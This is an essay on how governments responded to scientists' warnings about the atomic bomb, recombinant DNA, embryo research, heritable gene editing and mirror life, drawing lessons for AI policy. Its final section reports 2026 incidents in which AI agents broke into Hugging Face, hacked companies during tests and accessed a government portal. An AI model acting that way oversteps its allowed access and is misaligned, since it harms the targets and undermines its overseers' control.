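In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had written to President Franklin Roosevelt. It warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them, and it asked for money for American research. Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, delivered it that autumn. In response, Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, a veteran government scientist.

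The committee approved $6,000 for research and took months to pay it. Zachary Lerangis's Palladium article *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) reports that an army officer on the committee told Szilard it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good. By early 1941 the committee thought bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon.

Grace concluded that Szilard and Einstein alerted Roosevelt, but that the resulting committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. MIRI cautioned that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, also doubts that the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Popular histories often say that the letter started the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Wellerstein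 adds that the government encouraged this legend after the war by slipping copies of the letter into its official report on the bomb. The letter seemed to justify the project because it showed that a famous pacifist had thought the project necessary.

Grace interviewed Wellerstein for her study, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings. Ord, who also used her work, still gives Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved. The spending figures fit both views. Szilard won the government's interest and a little money, but he did not persuade it to build a bomb.

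### The British calculation

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Britain, made the calculation that changed officials' minds. A French physicist had estimated in 1939 that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons inside a material that reflected neutrons. In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily.

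Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent the British government a secret memorandum instead of publishing their findings. They warned that no shelter could protect large numbers of people, and that the best defence against a German bomb was the threat to retaliate with one. So they urged Britain to start work as soon as possible, even if it never intended to attack anyone with the weapon. The government set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and could be ready by the end of 1943.

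The committee estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. If officials had known the true cost, they might have decided against the project.

Briggs received a copy of the British report in Washington and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Lawrence argued the case to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research. Bush was sceptical and disliked people who went outside official channels. Once he accepted the British conclusions, he took them to Roosevelt and got approval in a single meeting.

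The US government spent $15 million on the work in the three years to September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the next three. In June 1944 the project employed some 125,000 people. Einstein's general warning had led to a slow-moving committee. The much larger programme resulted from a British estimate that gave a weight, a cost and a date for a bomb. People who brief officials about distant risks may need similarly specific evidence, though here the evidence persuaded officials to build the weapon.

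### How a warning can attract people to a danger

A warning about a powerful technology creates an attention hazard because people also learn from it that the technology may be possible. Suppose a government is considering a weapons project that costs 5 units and would be worth 20 if it succeeded. If officials think the chance of success is 10 per cent, they expect a return of 2 and do nothing. If a warning raises their estimate to 50 per cent, they expect a return of 10 and start work, even though nobody has told them how to build the weapon. If they also hear that an enemy may be building one, the project becomes more attractive still, because being without the weapon looks worse.

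Ord similarly argues that the mere fact that an atomic bomb was feasible was among the most valuable secrets of the war, because a government that tried and failed to build one would lose everything it had spent. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, so the Soviet Union learned of the British conclusions at about the same time as the American scientists. It later expanded its programme, and expanded it again after Hiroshima removed any doubt that a bomb was feasible. American secrecy also gave Soviet scientists a clue, because they noticed that the names of leading American physicists had disappeared from the journals.

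According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg later attributed his government's new interest in nuclear physics to concern about an American bomb. British and American scientists, in turn, feared a German one. Their fear was reasonable at the time, since Germany had started early and could afford the work (it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Manhattan Project cost). But Germany gave the work a low priority from 1942 and never came close to building a bomb. Wellerstein's blog post *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) describes how the Manhattan Project's publicists played up the race after Hiroshima. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

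A warning adds less to the danger when more people already know the idea behind it, so the risk of spreading the idea doesn't mean that everyone should have kept quiet. Once fission was public knowledge, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. Frisch believed that some German scientists had probably had his idea too. In 1934, when very few people knew of the danger, Szilard kept his idea secret, and officials weren't interested anyway.

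Knowing little about a rival can also start a race. In 1943 some American scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material from reactors. They knew almost nothing about the German reactors, so they began theoretical work on such poisons themselves, and stopped only when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

The effects of a warning are easy to confuse with the effects of publishing research. Grace blamed Joliot-Curie's paper for prompting several countries to start weapons programmes, but the paper reported an experiment and was not meant as a warning. Frisch and Peierls warned the British government in private, which kept their calculation from the Germans but not from Soviet spies.

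### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

In 1944, before the first atomic bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent an arms race. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the weapon, hoping this would build enough trust for the countries to control it together after the war.

When Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in 1944, Churchill flatly rejected his proposal to tell Stalin about the bomb. Churchill already knew the subject. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* traces his popular articles on nuclear weapons and energy back to 1927, when hardly any politician had thought about them. Seventeen years of awareness had made him no more willing to share the secret, which is a difficulty for the strategy of early engagement.

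Roosevelt was friendlier. He told Bohr that he agreed and that Churchill would probably come round. A month later he and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York state, and agreed to keep the project secret, to continue developing nuclear weapons after the war, and to put Bohr under surveillance. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, quotes this account from a case study by Samo Burja and Lerangis. Ord writes that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement. Roosevelt may have changed his mind, or he may have told Bohr what Bohr wanted to hear.

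With hindsight, Bohr's plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already inside the project. Churchill didn't know about them, so it would be unfair to call his refusal an under-reaction on those grounds. Ord isn't sure that the plan was a good idea given what was known in 1944, or that it would have prevented the Cold War.

### The appeals of 1945

In March 1945 Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein to send, this time about controlling nuclear weapons after the war. Roosevelt died in April without seeing it. President Harry Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, and the chemist Harold Urey went with him. Szilard warned of an arms race and proposed that scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me". According to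 Szilard, Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion.

In June a committee of scientists from the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. According to the Nuclear Museum, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, appointed the committee, and Eugene Rabinowitch was the report's main author. The committee warned of a nuclear arms race and recommended demonstrating the bomb without killing anyone before using it on a Japanese city.

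The government asked a panel of four scientists, Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, whether a demonstration of the bomb could persuade Japan to surrender, and they reluctantly concluded that it could not. Officials who wanted to follow scientific advice would therefore have had to choose which scientists to follow. On 17 July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

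Istvan Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* cites a letter that Szilard sent Bush in January 1944, asking for strict controls on uranium deposits. Szilard thought political action was unlikely unless bombs "have actually been used in this war" and the public had grasped how destructive they were. Some people in AI policy similarly hope that warning shots will prompt political action, but Hiroshima was itself a catastrophe.

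### The plans for international control

After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that the weapon was real. Most experts thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build one, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. In September 1945, Vannevar Bush warned Truman of a secret arms race and recommended international collaboration instead. Wellerstein says the idea of collaboration was common at first, even among military men.

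In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would have much less to find, because any country that mined uranium on its own would already be breaking the rules. If a country seized one of the plants, the others would notice well before it could build a weapon.

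Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added penalties for violators and barred the great powers from vetoing them. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons before they agreed on controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

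The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, as most experts had predicted. Zia Mian, who studies nuclear policy at Princeton, estimates that the number of nuclear weapons in the world peaked at 70,300 in 1986. Deep cuts began only in the late 1980s.

A study by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Langosco quotes, concluded that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control, and that success would have required "radically different historical circumstances". If so, even excellent early engagement would have failed in 1946, because the obstacle was distrust between two governments that both understood the danger. A reader of Langosco's post suggests that Hiroshima helped by giving people a horror of nuclear weapons that later prevented a worse war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since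 1945, but deterrence could also explain that.

At home, Szilard and other scientists successfully campaigned against leaving nuclear energy to the army, and in 1946 Congress gave it to a civilian commission. But the secrecy Szilard had started outlasted its purpose. Wellerstein traces how it spread from physicists censoring themselves in 1939 to the journals, then to Bush's civilian agency, and finally to the army. The people who built this system thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. It became permanent, which makes it a good example of a regulatory ratchet that began with an early warning.

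### Why officials acted on one message and ignored the other

Officials acted on scientists' warning that an atomic bomb was possible, though late and mainly because of the British. They largely ignored scientists' advice on restraint. A briefing can therefore persuade a government to take a technology seriously without persuading it to be careful. People cite Szilard both to show that scientists can get a government to act years before a danger arrives and to show that governments ignore scientists. Both claims are partly right, because they refer to different advice.

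Burja and Lerangis argue that leaders ignored Bohr and Szilard because the scientists lacked power, even though they had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders. They conclude that anyone who wants to influence decisions reliably must be the person who makes them. In his Palladium article, Lerangis contrasts Szilard, who could collect signatures but had no bargaining power, with Bush, who knew how Washington worked and had the support of an organised group of colleagues. In 1940 Bush got Roosevelt's approval for a new agency to develop weapons in a meeting that lasted less than ten minutes.

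This thesis explains the Byrnes meeting well, but it doesn't fit what happened with Oliphant or Bush. Oliphant held no office in Washington, yet he helped to change American policy within months. Bush had the institutional power that Szilard lacked. Lerangis describes him as generally leaving policy to generals and statesmen, but Wellerstein says he lobbied the secretary of war very hard for international control. Bush didn't get it either, although the US government was proposing it by 1946. Langosco accepts only a weaker version of the thesis, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work with.

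Wellerstein thinks popular histories exaggerate the role of lone visionaries because they make better stories, and that large organisations determined what happened. Among individuals, he regards Bush as probably the most important in starting the Manhattan Project, since only Bush had both the power and the will to turn small experiments into a programme for making bombs.

Whether leaders followed scientists' advice depended more on its content than on the adviser's standing. In 1941 scientists offered leaders a weapon that might win the war, but from 1944 they asked leaders to give up an advantage and trust a rival. Brazil's mayors took up tax reminders partly because they already wanted the revenue, and Roosevelt approved the bomb for a similar reason. One of Langosco's readers cites cases in which scientists' advice did lead to restraint, such as the Montreal Protocol and the 1975 Asilomar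 conference on genetic engineering, which Grace also studied. The reader argues that those scientists had no more influence than Bohr, but that governments had less reason to resist them.

### How a commercial technology differs

The atomic bomb is a poor guide to how governments treat a civilian product. In 1939 no company was going to build one, so the project could not begin until officials decided to fund it. This made the attention hazard unusually large. Companies develop commercial technology for profit whether or not anyone warns the government, so officials who receive a warning are learning about work that is happening anyway.

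Governments also have more ways to restrain a company than a rival state. The US government could not send inspectors to Soviet laboratories without Stalin's consent, but it can require a domestic manufacturer to test a product, report accidents or stop selling it. Courts, journalists, customers and competitors can add pressure. Almost none of these checks existed during the war, because the Manhattan Project was secret. Even Truman learned the details only after he became president.

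Ord points out that the scientists who built the bomb were working in a total war on something they knew was a weapon. A government that hears about a new medicine or a new kind of software usually has no enemy racing to use it first, so it can wait for tests. But when a commercial technology also has military uses, officials who hear that it is dangerous may do what Roosevelt did and try to get it before anyone else.

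## Biotechnology: recombinant DNA, embryo research and gene editing

Genetic engineering, unlike the atomic bomb, began in university laboratories in peacetime, and companies soon made money from it. Biologists have warned about their own field several times since the 1970s. MIRI notes that people sometimes cite the first warning, about recombinant DNA, as a case in which scientists spotted a danger in advance and dealt with it.

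### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial genes. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and the natural next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York state, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that a virus already used in laboratories might cause cancer in people, and called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and put the experiment on hold.

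Recombinant DNA combines material from different organisms. Making it was slow until 1973, when Herbert Boyer described a much easier method at a scientific conference. The scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. It also called for an international conference and for safety guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Nobody could enforce the pause, but every laboratory seems to have observed it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

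The warning was about experiments that people were ready to do that year. David Baltimore, who helped organise the conference, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. He knew of nobody who had foreseen the new method. In 1968 the biochemist Arthur Kornberg had already told a Senate subcommittee that molecular biology might soon have far-reaching social effects, according to Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for members of Congress. His statement was much too general to help anyone decide which experiments were safe.

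Grace was looking for precedents for AI safety work, which in 2015 mostly concerned risks at least fifteen years off. She concluded that Asilomar differed from this work most in how soon the risks were expected. Another difference was that eminent scientists led the effort over recombinant DNA, whereas leading AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk when she was writing. Asilomar is a better parallel now that some AI risks are immediate and more leading AI researchers are worried.

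### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had no good way to estimate the hazards because they had suspended the experiments needed to measure them. They therefore sorted experiments into levels of presumed danger and matched each level with precautions. These included physical measures, such as high-security laboratories, and biological ones, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

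Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the conference nearly failed to agree. He became director of the NIH a few months later and spent years dealing with the results. On the last evening, a law professor explained how courts might hold the scientists liable if anyone fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over their research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show the world that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people opposed it in a vote at the end of the next morning, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA.

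The new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day, and the NIH published full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. Grace found that companies took more care than most universities, because they had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to comply.

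It is uncertain how much the guidelines would have protected people if the danger had been real. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation at once, they only delay the catastrophe by about a month. The weakened *E. coli* also proved hardier than the scientists had believed.

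The feared dangers turned out to be effectively nonexistent. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether researchers could have known this in 1975. Since nobody had good evidence either way, a pause of about seven months was a modest precaution that would be hard to call an overreaction.

The false alarm does not seem to have ruined the scientists' reputation, although Clark's account of GPT-2 might lead us to expect that it would. Berg told Grace that being open about the risks earned scientists more public trust than they would have had if someone else had raised the issue. He is not a neutral judge, and the scientists also received plenty of criticism.

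### How the warning led to bills in Congress

The Asilomar conference alarmed the public, according to Time's *Doomsday*, an article from the height of the controversy. The scientists had left thinking they had calmed people's fears. Newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA ran frightening headlines, and two months after the conference Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings on it. He complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

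In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the precautions helped cause alarm. The guidelines required a special laboratory for riskier experiments, and in 1976 Harvard planned to build one. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared that "something could crawl out of the laboratory" and called the city council together. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend the riskier work while a citizens' board made up mostly of non-scientists studied the question. In February 1977 the council overruled the mayor and let the research resume, under rules that Time described as only slightly stricter than the federal ones.

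The Cambridge council acted much as supporters of early engagement would want a frightened government to act, although nobody had briefed it in advance. It had about seven months to think because the universities had agreed to wait, and it could start from the detailed NIH guidelines. The guidelines therefore served as policy prepared before the crisis, even though the NIH had not written them for city councils.

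Congress was dealing with a larger gap. The Harvard Crimson explained at the time that private companies could do any experiments they liked, and that the bills before both houses would extend the guidelines to everyone. Johnson records that the proposals of 1977 ranged from licensing laboratories to stopping the research completely until somebody had assessed the risks. Kennedy's bill would have set up a national commission to regulate the research. The main federal agencies concerned had also agreed the country needed a law.

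Scientists then campaigned against the bills that their warning had helped to provoke. By April 1977, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, Berg and other originators of the guidelines had concluded that they had vastly overstated the danger. In June, 137 scientists signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Harvard, by contrast, hired a lobbyist to press for federal standards in place of state or local ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The best Congress money can buy*. Kennedy's bill and a House bill introduced in 1978 both got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

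Grace concluded that the conference plausibly averted regulation. Working rules already existed, which made it easier for Congress to leave the matter alone. But Congress might never have considered a law in 1977 if scientists hadn't publicised their fears in 1974 and 1975. The warning probably made a law more likely at first and less likely later, and we can't tell which effect was larger. Berg told Grace that politicians also lost interest in banning the research because it had begun to look profitable.

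According to MIRI's summary, Grace did not try to answer whether averting regulation was good. With hindsight, there was almost no danger to the public for a law to prevent. But in early 1977, many experts still thought the precautions were necessary, and a company could have ignored all of them without breaking a federal rule. A short law extending the guidelines to companies would have been a reasonable response, though a complete halt would have been much harder to justify.

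### Rules that became looser

By 1978 the NIH had found its own guidelines unnecessarily restrictive. It issued a looser version that December, with a procedure for further changes. In 1980 it twice lowered the precautions required, and in July 1981 it exempted most experiments that used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, as about 80 per cent of studies did. Baltimore and a colleague wanted to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that took NIH money.

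The loosening of the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines is a good counterexample to the regulatory ratchet. The NIH could change the guidelines without asking Congress, and the researchers who advised it wanted them loosened. A statute would have been slower to change, unless Congress had left the details to an agency. Even with this flexibility, the first substantial relaxation came about twenty months after some of the guidelines' originators had decided that the danger was exaggerated. The advisory committee also had so many researchers on it that it might have relaxed the rules just as readily on weaker evidence of safety.

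### Who decided what counted as a risk

Historians have criticised Asilomar for the questions it left out. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants assessed the experiments they themselves wanted to do and ignored "commercial ventures or other possible non-academic uses or misuses". The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. One working group disagreed with the conference's recommendations, but the organisers would not publish its views at length. Krimsky suspected they feared that open disagreement would encourage outsiders to take control.

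Baltimore and Berg defended the narrow agenda as the reason the conference succeeded. They thought scientists could agree on how to contain a bacterium, but not on moral questions such as research on embryos. They were probably right, but the narrow agenda also meant that the people who most wanted the research to continue decided which risks to discuss. Berg, Watson and another organiser, Maxine Singer, noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

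Warnings about recombinant DNA led to understanding and preparation, though mainly within one agency. Scientists warned the NIH, which understood them, formed an expert committee and wrote rules. NIH officials were unusually easy to convince because many were biologists. Congress understood the subject less well and prepared much less. No accident happened, so we don't know whether the NIH or Congress would have responded to one proportionately.

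### Embryo research in Britain and the United States

Britain dealt with the moral questions separately. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in July 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and on research using human embryos. The Warnock report of July 1984 recommended a licensing authority backed by law. It also recommended allowing researchers to study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, shortly before the first traces of a nervous system appear, and making it a crime to continue beyond that. Three of the sixteen committee members opposed all research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos for research.

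The report did not persuade Parliament straight away. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the debating time. Doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that year and spent the next few years explaining to politicians what the research was for. In April 1990 the Commons voted again and supported research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 adopted most of Warnock's scheme.

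If the government had legislated immediately after the Warnock report, Parliament might well have passed a ban. The report provided a workable compromise, but supporters needed almost six more years to win a majority for it. Someone who warns a government only a year or two before a crisis may not have that long.

The law has been stable and fairly permissive. Parliament extended it to stem-cell research in 2001 and revised it in 2008 without abandoning the 14-day limit. In November 2001 a court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, just as an Italian doctor was talking about cloning babies in Britain. Within three weeks Parliament passed a very short act that made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman but left researchers free to apply for licences to study cloned cells. The US House of Representatives had voted that July to ban human cloning for research as well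 as for reproduction, though the Senate never passed the bill.

Early deliberation alone does not explain why Britain did better, because the United States had deliberated earlier. In 1979 a federal ethics board concluded that some embryo research was acceptable and proposed the same 14-day limit that Warnock proposed five years later. The government took no action on the report and let the board lapse in 1980. Federal rules allowed no funding for such research without the board's approval, so its lapse amounted to a funding ban, which lasted until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. In 1996 Congress banned federal money for research that destroys embryos, and it has renewed that ban every year since.

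American law is therefore stricter than British law about public funding but looser otherwise. No federal statute stops a privately funded researcher from keeping an embryo beyond 14 days, though some states forbid embryo research entirely. Stem cell policy also changed with the president. George W. Bush restricted funding in 2001, and Barack Obama relaxed the restrictions in 2009. A judge briefly halted the funding in 2010.

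West Germany held an official inquiry at about the same time as Warnock, and its 1990 law banned almost all research on embryos. That law has also been stable, so early deliberation may help produce lasting rules without making them permissive. Abortion politics in the United States and the memory of Nazi medicine in Germany probably influenced the content of each country's rules more than early deliberation did.

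Embryo research in Britain is the strongest success in this group because every step in the chain worked. Experts advised the government, Parliament came to understand the subject, a specialist regulator existed by 1991, and the response to the cloning scare was narrow. However, most opponents of embryo research thought it was wrong, and few feared that it would kill large numbers of people. A government can stay calm more easily about a moral dispute than about a deadly accident.

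### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Heritable gene editing is the closest case to a warning followed by a crisis. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child inherits the change and can pass it on. It became practical after 2012, when researchers showed that a tool called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 a team in Guangzhou, China, reported that it had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

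That December the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore. Its organisers supported laboratory research but said it would be irresponsible to create a gene-edited baby until the method was safe enough and society broadly agreed that it should be used. Scientists discussed the moral question that Asilomar had left out, but they did not explain how anyone would recognise broad agreement.

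Congress had already begun to act, and on 18 December 2015, two weeks after the summit, President Obama signed a spending law with a clause that stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of heritable editing. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) describes this as the latest of several times Congress cut short a national debate about a new science. The clause came before any crisis. Congress had to renew it each year, and it didn't forbid editing embryos in a laboratory. If it was an overreaction, it was a mild one, because few scientists thought the method was ready for patients.

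On 25 November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to disable a gene called CCR5 and make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent him from passing it on. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and He Jiankui could not rule out unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA. A third child with edited DNA was born the following year.

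The warning did not stop He Jiankui, who knew about the scientific debate and had told several American researchers about his plans. Some of them advised him against it, but none alerted the authorities in time. Reports published after the summit may also have made the warning less clear. In 2017 the American academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions. That was a reasonable view, but someone impatient to be first could take it as encouragement.

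China's government had received plenty of warning. Its academy of sciences had helped to organise the summit, and a 2003 health ministry rule already banned clinics from using genetically altered embryos for reproduction. But the rule carried no criminal penalty, and officials did not strengthen it after 2015. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day of the news, and the government ordered He to stop his work. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court used this general offence because no law dealt with gene-edited babies.

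China then made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with a maximum sentence of seven years in the most serious cases. The law took more than two years to prepare, came into force in March 2021, and left laboratory research legal. This response looks proportionate, even though the government had not prepared for the event.

The World Health Organization set up an expert committee within weeks of the announcement. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called on countries to agree to a temporary worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. The WHO committee agreed that nobody should attempt it yet, but did not endorse a formal moratorium. In July 2021 the committee recommended that countries register experiments and make it easier to report unethical ones, but the WHO has no power to enforce these recommendations. In Russia,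 the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, and the health ministry replied that it was too soon.

No major country banned all gene editing in response. Doctors continued to test edits that patients could not pass on to their children, and in November 2023 Britain became the first country to approve a CRISPR treatment, for two blood disorders.

This is encouraging for early engagement, and the summit probably helped. Because scientists had agreed on a standard three years earlier, governments heard a fairly consistent message within days that distinguished making babies from doing research. But there are other explanations. Nobody had died, and the public could not see any injury. Many countries had banned heritable editing years before, often for moral reasons, so they had little left to do. A ban also caused little disruption, since no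 established industry depended on editing embryos.

In China, the warning reached officials and the scientific establishment understood it. The government did not prepare, yet it still responded moderately. Preparation might instead have helped prevent the experiment. The researcher might have acted differently in 2017 if he had faced seven years in prison, and a colleague might have if they had known where to report him.

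### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 an international group of 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life can take two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might not be able to fight it off. Many of the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either.

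The scientists published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report, proposing that nobody create mirror life without convincing evidence that it was safe. They estimated that it was at least a decade away, and that even that timeline would require spending comparable to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). This gave governments far more time than biologists had in 1974. As with recombinant DNA, some of the people raising the alarm had wanted to do the work. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several had seen a mirror organism as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells.

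Some researchers told the scientists that it was too early to call for a moratorium on something nobody could make. The danger is also uncertain. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Testing this on a mirror bacterium would require creating one. Yet even some defenders of risky virus research, including the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, oppose making mirror organisms. The two argued in June 2026 that even a remote chance of an escape matters if it could threaten human existence. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson, who has criticised them for years over virus research, praised the clarity of their conclusion.

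Supporters of early action give different reasons for it. The Straits Times article argues that it gives governments time to develop proportionate safeguards instead of imposing them afterwards. This is close to the usual case for early engagement. RAND's report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, is more pessimistic. It expects few reliable early signs and warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If that is right, a prepared government would have no later chance to respond in a measured way, and the reason to act early would mainly be to prevent the disaster rather than to avoid overreaction.

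RAND recommends that the United States approach China and other scientific powers first, because rules agreed only among allies could start a race. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would begin with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, and leave stronger government action for later. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned that researchers had already built several of the necessary parts, including mirror enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus. They wanted a global forum to agree on limits, ECOticias reports.

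The United States took the most concrete step on 20 July 2026 with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes biological agents more harmful in any of seven ways. According to a footnote, this includes creating mirror organisms. The policy does not ban research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, or purely computational work, unless that work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concerns.

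The ban on mirror organisms came less than two years after the warning, which is fast for a government. President Trump had ordered the policy in May 2025, after years of argument over whether virus research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and mirror life was not the main reason for it. But people worried about mirror life had a clear and limited request ready when that argument led to a new rule. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomed the footnote as close to what many signatories of the *Science* article had wanted.

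That footnote does little harm, since no laboratory can yet build a mirror organism and no treatment depends on one. The rest of the policy may do more. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules feared that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other experts said it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work could lose federal funding for up to five years, so some may avoid useful experiments that come close to the policy's definition of such work. Supporters of a modest measure can therefore see it adopted as part of a much broader policy that they did not design.

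By October 2026 scientists had clearly warned governments about mirror life, and official advisers in several places had understood the warning. Preparation had begun but was limited. The American policy binds recipients of federal money and only "strongly encourages" other institutions to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new statute. The NIH guidelines of 1976 also did not bind privately funded research, but companies chose to comply. Congress has not yet decided whether to rely on voluntary compliance again.

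## How governments reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems did several of the things that people had been warning governments about for as much as a decade. The first shock, in the spring, was Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An AI system also gained access to an Australian government portal. None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, so they count as warning shots. Because governments had been warned beforehand, 2026 is the first substantial test in AI of whether early warnings prevent overreaction later.

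### The American executive order

In early May, the Trump administration was considering whether to require government clearance before developers released some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. This was a big change for an administration that had revoked Biden's much weaker testing rule on its first day.

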